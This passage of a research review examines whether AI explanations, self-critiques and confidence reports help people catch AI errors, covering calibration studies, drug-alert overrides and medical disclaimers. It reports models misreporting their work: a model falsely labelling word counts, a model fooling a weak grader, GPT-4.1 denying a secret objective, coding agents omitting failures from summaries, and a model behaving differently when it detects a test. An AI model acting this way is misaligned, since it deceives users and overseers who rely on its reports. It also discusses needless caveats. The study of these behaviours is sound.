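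On the 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two answers, while GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%. The increase was 17.4 points when the AI's first answer was right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as overreliance, but people did no worse on the AI's errors than they had without help, though the second answer mostly failed to help them find a better one.

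This is probably because people stuck to the first suggestion even when the second was correct. The medical students in Khanna and colleagues' study may have done something similar when they saw two possible drugs and an explanation that favoured the first. Randomising the order of the answers would show how much of the problem comes from the order.

Xu and colleagues also tried Jain and colleagues' method of combining people and AI, which gives people the questions on which the AI is least confident. Across all their test questions, the best combination was right 69.3% of the time, barely more than the AI alone at 68.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions, so the method could not reliably give people the cases they could correct. In the tests on deceptive behaviour, the AI's confidence was no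 better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Self-critique against a defence of the same answer

None of these experiments compared how accurately people judged an AI's answer when some saw a justification of it and others saw a self-critique. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* compared giving people critiques with giving them no help, and left the comparison with explanations to future work. The closest test with people is the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, which compared justifications with uncertainty explanations and found no significant difference.

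*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison, but its judges are AI models. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and then defended its solution. In one condition, a weaker model judged whether the solution was right after reading only this defence. In the other, it also read arguments from a critic, a second copy of the strong model that could agree or disagree with the solution.

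The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before, so overreliance fell without the usual rise in underreliance.

The critique probably helped partly because the critic was free to agree. The critic disagreed more often when the solution was wrong, so its disagreement was informative, unlike that of a devil's advocate, who objects regardless. Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve the judge's decisions, so one critique gave most of the benefit.

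In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions for themselves much less often when a critic was present, and summarised its disagreement instead of verifying it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checks the critic's claims. This is still a hypothesis, because it rests on only five pairs.

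Even this experiment doesn't test replacing a justification with a critique, because judges who read the critique also read the defence. It also can't show how people would respond. A person might be more willing than a weak model to check a specific objection, or might lack the time.

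## Tests of whether models can find their own errors and report them

The AI critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. An AI that explains why its own answer may be wrong has the same limit. It has to recognise that the answer is doubtful, find the flaw and report it, and it can fail at any step. Researchers can test all three steps without human readers by comparing a model's statements about its work with the known errors in that work.

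### Recognising a doubtful answer

For *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected 46,157 answers from 33 language models to multiple-choice exam questions, each with a stated confidence from 0 to 100. Discrimination, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, which used different questions, people who read models' default explanations reached only about 0.6.

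Even a model that scores 0.81 could put a warning on only about 48% of its wrong answers if it also put one on 10% of its right ones, assuming that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. A warning would then be 4.8 times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That is a good reason to check an answer, but much too weak a reason to reject one if the AI is right 96% of the time.

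Confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects (0.75 on average) and least informative in formal reasoning and natural science (both about 0.66). A model's confidence can also be informative overall but useless in one subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 overall, but 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on science. Cacioli considers most such single-model profiles unreliable, although this gap was too large to be sampling noise.

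Data-processing errors can distort these measurements. In the first version of the data, the software had entered a default of 50 for 980 of one model's 1,500 confidence values because it found no number. These defaults made the model appear to have almost no discrimination (0.53), but it scored 0.80 without them.

A newer model can improve its discrimination by becoming less confident in the errors it still makes, or by no longer making the confident errors that lowered the older model's score. Cacioli separated the two by looking at questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

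| Older → newer model | Older model's confident errors | Newer model got right | Change in confidence on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 → 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 → V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |

Gemma 4 fixed most of the errors, but its average confidence was 90.8 on the 32 questions it newly got wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 fixed fewer errors and became noticeably less confident in the answers that were still wrong. Someone who switches to Gemma 4 will therefore see fewer errors but get little warning of those that remain.

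### Calibration on easy and hard questions

Models are also overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, found that confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic problems from the law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia.

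To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which can be calculated from life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. A system that warns users when its confidence falls below a fixed level would therefore warn too rarely on hard questions and too often on easy ones.

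Models marketed as reasoning models did much better at this task. Across all margins, their stated figure averaged 53.5%, compared with a true figure of 54.2%. For ordinary chat models, the stated figure averaged 66.5%, compared with a true figure of 52.8%.

Some newer models do about as well as a careful person at answering questions and estimating whether their answers are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions and calculated Brier scores, which reward both accuracy and honest probabilities (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and one volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the newer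 models in the test.

Forecasting success on a research problem is much harder. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis, estimate its chance of settling each one and then try. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

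The model's estimates still ranked the problems usefully, with a discrimination of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for precise figures, but the example shows that badly calibrated confidence can still help someone decide where to look first.

### How the wording changes the answer

The same model can report quite different levels of confidence depending on how it is asked. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) measured the confidence of five small Qwen2.5 models in three ways. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", or decided whether to answer or pass. In the third version, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and a pass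 earned nothing.

The three measures were only weakly correlated (from −0.07 to 0.25). The models stated a confidence of 90 or higher in 87% of cases, yet they declined to answer 27% of those same questions. Under the scoring rules, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would always answer.

According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), small models also stated higher confidence when the prompt opened with approval or criticism, and their stated confidence then matched their internal probabilities less well. An assistant could therefore sound more confident to a pleased or annoyed user without being right more often.

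Newer models' reported confidence seems steadier, but the evidence is limited. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used 99 trivia questions, on which DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 made only nine and eight errors respectively. Rewording the request for confidence, with the answer held fixed, moved the reported confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

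The two studies had opposite results on whether agreement among repeated answers is a better guide to correctness than stated confidence. For the Qwen models, agreement among ten answers was about twice as good as stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the newer models, stated confidence had a discrimination of 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement with three further answers had only 0.77 and 0.79. The studies used different models, questions and numbers of repeats, so a developer would have to test both measures on their own assistant.

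Chatbot users mostly see words rather than numbers. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted models' hedges into confidence scores, using a small model trained on people's ratings of hedging phrases. Most models, including GPT-5, hedged poorly by default. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5-mini's hedges had a discrimination of 0.54. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised this to 0.60, and asking it for a number instead gave 0.74. So the model had information about its errors that its ordinary phrasing left out. A developer could ask for the number first and then choose wording to match, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

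### Finding the flaw

A model's confidence can be informative even if the model has not identified a particular mistake. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg tried to predict, before a model answered, whether its repeated answers would disagree. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, a simple classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as one that used the model's early layers. Models often get some kinds of questions wrong, so a model asked to explain its doubt may have no reason to give except that the question looks hard.

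In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside help. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and check their work before answering. The conjecture study indicates what such a model can now do.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra worked on the problems with web search, calculation tools and parallel copies of itself, some of which acted as reviewers. For each problem, it recorded the smallest remaining obstacle. The researchers accepted a solution only after a separate copy had checked its assumptions, calculations and scope. They then had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs.

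Of the 92 problems that were open when it made its forecasts, the model ended up with answers to 11, all correct for the problems as written. For 75 others, which are still open, it claimed only partial progress. The model had greatly overestimated its chances beforehand, but the process reliably detected failure afterwards. In one case, the model had forecast a 90% chance of success and ended by naming the inequalities it could not prove. This kind of error-focused explanation is very useful because it shows a mathematician exactly what is missing.

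But a model rereading its own answer would have much less help than this. Lean rejects any invalid step, and few other fields have a comparable tool. We also can't tell from the record how often the reviewers rejected a sound argument, since a problem would look unsolved if they had rejected a correct solution to it.

Two of the 11 answers also depended on conditions being missing from the researchers' versions of the problems. In one, setting a quantity to zero removed the difficulty. The proofs were correct for the problems as written, so checking them could not reveal the omissions. A person who knew the intended problems had to notice them.

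Without such tools, the benefit of self-checking varies. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that having a model verify its own answer helps only with some tasks, model families and prompts. In Meyer and colleagues' small test, Claude Sonnet 5's discrimination was 0.96 when it judged its answer afterwards and 0.94 when it stated its confidence along with the answer. DeepSeek Flash's later judgements had worse discrimination (0.92 against 0.96) and were much too doubtful. They gave its answers a 78% chance of being right on average, when 91% were right, so many of its doubts would have been false alarms.

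Michael and colleagues also gave their 11 models prewritten answers, about half of them false, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were overconfident in these answers.

### Leniency towards one's own answers

Self-criticism has another weakness if models judge their own work too leniently. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) reports that a chat model states more confidence in an answer it gave itself than in the same answer when the prompt presents it as the user's. Who gave the answer doesn't affect whether it is right, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong.

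This suggests that an easy remedy is to show the model its answer as if someone else had written it. That would help a reader only if confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

Asking the model to try again doesn't remove the problem either. In Meyer and colleagues' test, DeepSeek Flash repeated its original answer in all three further attempts for four of its nine errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for two of its eight. A system that bases its objections on disagreement between attempts, as Srinivasan and Thomason's last system did, would show the user no objection to errors like these.

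### Confessions

A model may also find a flaw in its answer and not report it. Training can encourage this, because an answer that admits a shortcut may earn a lower score than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method meant to remove that incentive.

The model first answers a request as usual. A further message then asks it for a confession, a separate report on the answer. In it, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, the answer's reward depends on the usual qualities, such as correctness and helpfulness. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the answer's reward. Admitting a broken rule therefore raises the confession's score without lowering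 the answer's reward. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* adds that the researchers used this kind of training 25% of the time and kept it separate from training on the tasks.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, wrote "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words, "(18)" after one of 19 and "(12)" after one of 20. It had written in its private reasoning that the counts might not be exact. The labels could have misled a hurried reader or an automatic grader. In its confession, the model wrote that the letter had failed the word-count requirement and cited the first sentence, which anyone can check by counting.

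OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke rule-breaking, shortcuts and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher:

share of violations missed = 4.4% / share of cases with a violation

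If the model broke an instruction in half of the cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, or 22% if it broke one in a fifth of the cases. OpenAI counted false alarms, in which the model confesses to a violation it didn't commit, separately from the 4.4%. It describes both missed confessions and false alarms as mostly honest confusion.

Almost all the violations the model failed to report occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confessions therefore work well for violations the model has detected and much less well for mistakes it hasn't. The model will find some of those mistakes when it rechecks its answer, but a confession that reports no violations is weak evidence that the answer is right.

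This limit is unsurprising given the training method. OpenAI rewarded the model for giving an evidence-backed account of what it believed it had done, so OpenAI didn't need labels showing whether the model had really complied. Such training can make a model more candid about what it has noticed without giving it new information about what it has missed.

The method held up against a poor grader. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model increasingly fooled the weak grader with its answers, while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had not complied. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the grader.

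This depends on developers not penalising models for what they confess. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could become less reliable if developers used them to train away the behaviour they reveal, because a model that hid its violations would then score as well as one that had none.

### Learning honesty from small admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried a simpler kind of training in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and used each one twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, a user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 short conversations.

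The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret instruction. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors, and the secret instruction was to use only American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive, and to keep this confidential. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained version nearly always admitted it, and wrongly claimed to have one in at most 1% of the comparison cases without one. With further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

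Remarkably, admitting errors about school subjects carried over to such different situations. But the model only reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had managed to do it, and that information was already in its instructions. The result is therefore about the model's willingness to report, not its ability to notice errors.

The phrasing of the questions mattered here too. Opening with a multiple-choice question worked better than asking what the secret objective was, and questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. After training, the model pursued the hidden objectives about as successfully as before.

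### Faults that coding agents leave out

People who give an AI agent a long programming task often read only its closing summary, so an honest summary may be their best chance of learning what went wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a pre-release test of whether the model's summaries are honest. The testers gave the model the record of a finished coding session containing failures a user would probably miss, such as failed tests or missing features, and asked it to summarize its work. Claude Opus 4.8 left out the failures 3.7% of the time.

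Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's account of a system card from June 2026, gives 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. If these figures carry over to ordinary work, a summary by the newer model is much more likely to mention a failure. They may not fully carry over because, according to the same account, Fable 5 behaves differently when it seems to detect a test.

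The test also measures noticing failures and reporting them together, since a model can omit a failure because it overlooked it or because it chose not to mention it. Another test for Claude Opus 4.8 measures only reporting. It counts cases in which the model notices that the logic behind some figures is questionable but reports them as if nothing were wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 never did this, but a model could get the same result and still overlook many faulty figures, because the test counts only problems that the model has noticed.

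In the summary test, the testers wrote the session in advance, so its failures did not come from the model's own misunderstandings. A model that had misread the task would probably misread it again when writing the summary. Like the test of hidden objectives, the summary test is better evidence of candour about visible faults than of an ability to find hidden ones.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

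A model can be right to doubt an answer but give the wrong reason. Sun and colleagues devised a test for this while developing CLUE, the method that produced the windmill explanation.

They take a claim with its evidence and measure the model's uncertainty as entropy over three verdicts: supported, refuted or neutral. They then insert a random adjective or adverb, for example by changing "a windmill" to "a modern windmill", and measure the entropy again. If the inserted word changes the uncertainty a lot, an honest account of that uncertainty should tend to mention it. If the word changes almost nothing, the account has little reason to. Over many insertions, the score is the correlation

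r = (M₁ − M₀) / SD × √(q(1 − q))

Here M₁ is the average change in entropy when the explanation mentions the inserted word, and M₀ is the average change when it doesn't. SD is the standard deviation of all the changes, and q is the share of explanations that mention the word. A score of zero means explanations mention influential words no more often than unimportant ones.

Sun and colleagues applied the test to three mid-sized models on two sets of fact-checking claims. When they simply prompted the models to explain their uncertainty by pointing to conflicts and agreements in the evidence, all six scores were negative, from −0.03 to −0.13, meaning the explanations were slightly more likely to mention words that hardly mattered than words that mattered.

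CLUE, which gives the model the pairs of phrases to discuss, raised the scores to between 0.005 and 0.089. A second version, which also shifts the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes, scored between 0.020 and 0.102.

The direction of the change is encouraging, but 0.102 is still a weak relationship. Suppose explanations mention the inserted word half the time, and the changes in entropy have a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 0.10 would then mean an average change of 0.12 for the words they mention and 0.10 for the words they don't. A reader could not safely conclude from one such explanation that the conflict it describes made the model uncertain.

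The test covers only inserted words, but the real source of doubt may be something in the original text or a gap in the model's knowledge. It also counts the inserted word as mentioned even if the word appears only because the explanation quotes the phrase around it. And the method requires access to the model's internal probabilities and attention, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models.

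People's preferences between CLUE and plain prompting are inconclusive. Twelve participants ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from plain prompting and one from each version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that CLUE ranked first for overall quality 68% of the time, against 33% for plain prompting, but random ranking would have given CLUE 67% because it produced two of the three explanations. CLUE did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73%. The version that scored highest for faithfulness ranked slightly below the other for overall quality, possibly because it kept to extracted phrases that were sometimes fragments.

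Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the model's uncertainty. If a model is confidently wrong, as Gemma 4 often was on its new errors, the explanation would accurately describe why the model had almost no doubt about its answer.

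## Field studies, deployed assistants and the rules they are given

Even if a model accurately reports why it might be wrong, the report may not help a busy person at work. Laboratory participants judge a few cases with known answers, but people at work may judge hundreds under time pressure and never learn which decisions were right.

### Screening entries for an innovation prize

The most direct field test of justifying explanations took place at MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds social enterprises. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a competition on access to healthcare. The evaluators made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject an entry, working either without AI, with a GPT-4 recommendation, or with the recommendation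 and a written rationale.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure in detail. Seventy-two of the evaluators were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked under two of the three conditions, with a 2.5-minute countdown for each entry.

An entry had to meet five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three as matters of fact, such as whether a prototype exists. The other two are matters of judgement, such as whether the entry is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. For each criterion, GPT-4 gave the probability that the entry met it and a rationale of about 200 words. The system recommended passing an entry only if every probability reached 75%, a threshold the researchers chose because MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half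 of the entries. It recommended passing 20 of the 48.

The table shows how often evaluators made the decision that the AI recommended, or would have recommended in the condition without AI.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

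The rationales made a clear difference only in the last row. Evaluators can look for a prototype in the application, but they have little to check a rationale against when judging whether an idea is good enough. Experts and non-experts responded about equally.

The 2025 version reports that evaluators screened better with AI recommendations than without AI, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. Evaluators followed the AI more when it gave rationales, but their screening did not improve further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which recommendations improved decisions only when given without rationales, as the 2024 version had also found. The benefit of recommendations alone is therefore the more consistent finding.

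According to the newest version, rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The researchers attribute this to people reading persuasive text instead of checking for themselves. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the AI's advice to reject an entry too often, and so turned away more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance.

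The kind of error the AI caused probably depended on how strict it was. The AI passed only 42% of entries, while unaided evaluators passed 68%, those with recommendations 62% and those with rationales 57%. Following a strict AI more closely means rejecting more good entries. If the AI had been lenient, equally persuasive rationales might have led evaluators to pass more bad ones.

Mouse-click records give some support to the idea that checking helps people resist the AI's rationale. When the AI gave a rationale for rejecting an entry on a matter of fact, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. But people chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the AI may have looked harder for evidence.

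Nobody in the experiment saw reasons why the AI's recommendation might be wrong, so the results are evidence against explanations that justify a recommendation, but they don't show that error-focused explanations would help. Lane and colleagues suggest that an AI could offer several tentative perspectives on matters of judgement, but they did not test this. Some screeners suggested recording their own opinion before seeing the AI's. That might slow screening, and Boussioux told the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that AI help had not made it faster.

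### Drug alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have far more experience with warnings than AI companies do. Prescribing software interrupts doctors with an alert when, for example, two of a patient's drugs may interact. These alerts are about a doctor's decision rather than an AI's answer, so they are closer to a critique than to an AI's caveat about itself. They still show what happens when people see many warnings every day.

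Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96%, with a median of 87%. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Labelling alerts as highly severe does not solve the problem if the software uses the label too often. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe".

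Most of these overrides may be correct. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive-care staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and that about 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, then, staff correctly dismiss about 76, mistakenly dismiss 14 and accept 10. Even if all 10 accepted alerts deserved attention, staff dismissed 14 of the 24 that did. The unnecessary alerts may have contributed to these mistakes by making staff used to dismissing alerts quickly.

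A doctor can also override an alert and still follow up on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which users overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. At the Saudi hospital, doctors said in about 60% of overrides that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as the alert recommended. Some doctors may have picked a reason just to close the alert quickly. But if they did what they said they would, treating every override as a failure misclassifies many useful warnings.

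*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* summarises the best evidence on showing fewer warnings, a trial of 9,887 patients across several intensive-care units. The trial limited interaction alerts to those highly relevant to intensive care. Staff then gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and monitored more of the remaining ones properly. This is stronger evidence than a change in override rates because it measures what patients received.

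*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre whose software produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new ones more readily. Higher acceptance doesn't show that patients were safer, since the centre could also have removed alerts that mattered.

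Using more information about the patient can make alerts more specific. At the teaching hospital, false alarms arose partly because the software ignored details such as heart rhythm measurements. A single type of drug combination produced almost half of the "very severe" alerts, so better rules for it could have removed much of the burden.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a much narrower alert, which appeared when a doctor prescribed certain painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of these alerts, far fewer than is usual for interaction alerts. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and only about 4% for the others. Doctors presumably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug once would tolerate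 it again, which suggests that people are more likely to dismiss even a specific warning when they know something relevant that it leaves out.

Other kinds of alert differ in many ways besides specificity, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of specificity. Selecting alerts carefully doesn't guarantee that doctors will accept them. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary-care practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, but doctors still overrode 60% of the rest between 2009 and 2011.

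The form of a warning seems to matter too. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. The hospital used different types of alert for different problems, so part of this gap reflects how serious the problems were. But a caveat at the bottom of an AI's answer is most like a reminder, and doctors almost always ignored reminders.

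### Disclaimers in AI answers

AI assistants give general warnings less often than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, submitting each item three times. They counted answers containing a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor.

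| Year of model | Medical questions answered with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The first figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the last is an average of four models. The fall is still large among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

The result for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that the share of image answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but their figures for individual 2025 models average about 10.4%. A misplaced decimal point could explain the difference. Nearly all of the 2025 image disclaimers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included one in 68.8% of its chest X-ray answers. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none in their image answers.

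Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. The evidence on alerts gives a reason to doubt that every answer should carry one. A statement that the model is not a doctor applies equally to its right and wrong answers, so patients would probably learn to skip it if they saw it every time.

Adapting the message to the case is more promising. The image models already did this to some extent, adding disclaimers more often when they interpreted high-risk images, such as suspicious mammograms, than low-risk ones. This can be useful even if the high-risk answers are no less accurate, because a mistake there would do more harm. The pattern was much less sensible for text questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo put disclaimers on 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety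 and drug interactions, where a mistake can also be dangerous.

Models with more accurate diagnoses also tended to use fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64 across all images). By the break-even condition, undirected doubt does more harm as a model improves, so some decline in disclaimers could be an improvement, depending on what replaced them. Naming a symptom that would change the diagnosis is more useful than mentioning the lack of a medical licence, but the study did not count answers that named such symptoms. It also tested models through developers' interfaces, not the consumer apps, and its newest models date from early 2025.

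### Whether raters prefer confident answers

Sharma and colleagues could not determine why disclaimers disappeared. One possible cause is training on people's ratings, if raters prefer answers that express no doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined human preference datasets used in such training and found that raters were biased against text expressing uncertainty.

Even a mild preference could have a large effect. In the standard mathematics of preference training, if two versions of an answer differ only in whether they include a caveat, fully optimised training changes their odds as follows:

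new odds of the confident version = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

Here q is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the confident version, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If raters prefer the confident version 60% of the time and β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds of the model giving that version rise by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that used to include the caveat half of the time would then include it in fewer than 2% of answers. Real training stops short of this optimum and also rewards other qualities, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can sharply reduce how often a model includes caveats.

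Raters' preferences can do harm because people often don't like the explanations that help them most. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which the most beneficial design for decision support received the worst ratings. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, people rated justifications highly but made no better decisions with them.

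The paper's remedy is to reward explanations for the quality of the decisions people make after reading them. This targets the right outcome, but it requires tasks with known answers. OpenAI's training for confessions avoids the problem differently, by scoring a model's report of its faults separately from its answer. Neither method removes the commercial incentive to offer an assistant that users enjoy.

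### What developers ask of their models

The leading developers' written rules favour specific doubts over routine disclaimers. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to be as honest as a conscientious professional about what it did and didn't do and any mistakes it made. But Anthropic lists needless caveats among the familiar failures of an overcautious assistant.

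Anthropic therefore favours an error-focused explanation when there is a real doubt or fault. On contested political questions it asks for balanced information, which is closer to a two-sided explanation. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, has a more explicit test. Under the 2025 versions, the model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. Expressing other doubts only lengthens the answer. This test is close to the condition for when a check is worthwhile, because it depends on the stakes as well as the chance of error.

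OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model that hedged everything would avoid the worst outcome but never reach the best one. To do well on this ranking, a model has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Under the Model Spec, models should also volunteer that they may have made a mistake in an earlier step or taken a questionable action. That favours something like a self-critique, particularly from agents whose work the user hasn't watched. However, OpenAI prefers models to express uncertainty in conversational wording rather than percentages by default. This reads more naturally but may lose information, as it did in Tao and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini.

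These documents describe intended behaviour, which a model may not follow. A rule against needless caveats is also hard to apply when the model can't identify which caveats are needed. If it drops the wrong ones, its answers will be more pleasant to read but harder to check.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is usually not classed as high-risk.

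Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's limitations, its expected accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

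Article 13 therefore favours error-focused information about the system as a whole, but allows explanations that justify individual outputs. Describing a system's limitations in general terms can backfire. Students relied more on a "contrast detector" after learning why it might err. Naming a specific condition that makes errors more likely can work better if the reader can tell when it applies. For example, a doctor who knows that a system is less accurate on blurred scans can check those scans more carefully. Article 13 requires this information to reach the organisation that deploys the system, but the person making the decision may never read it.

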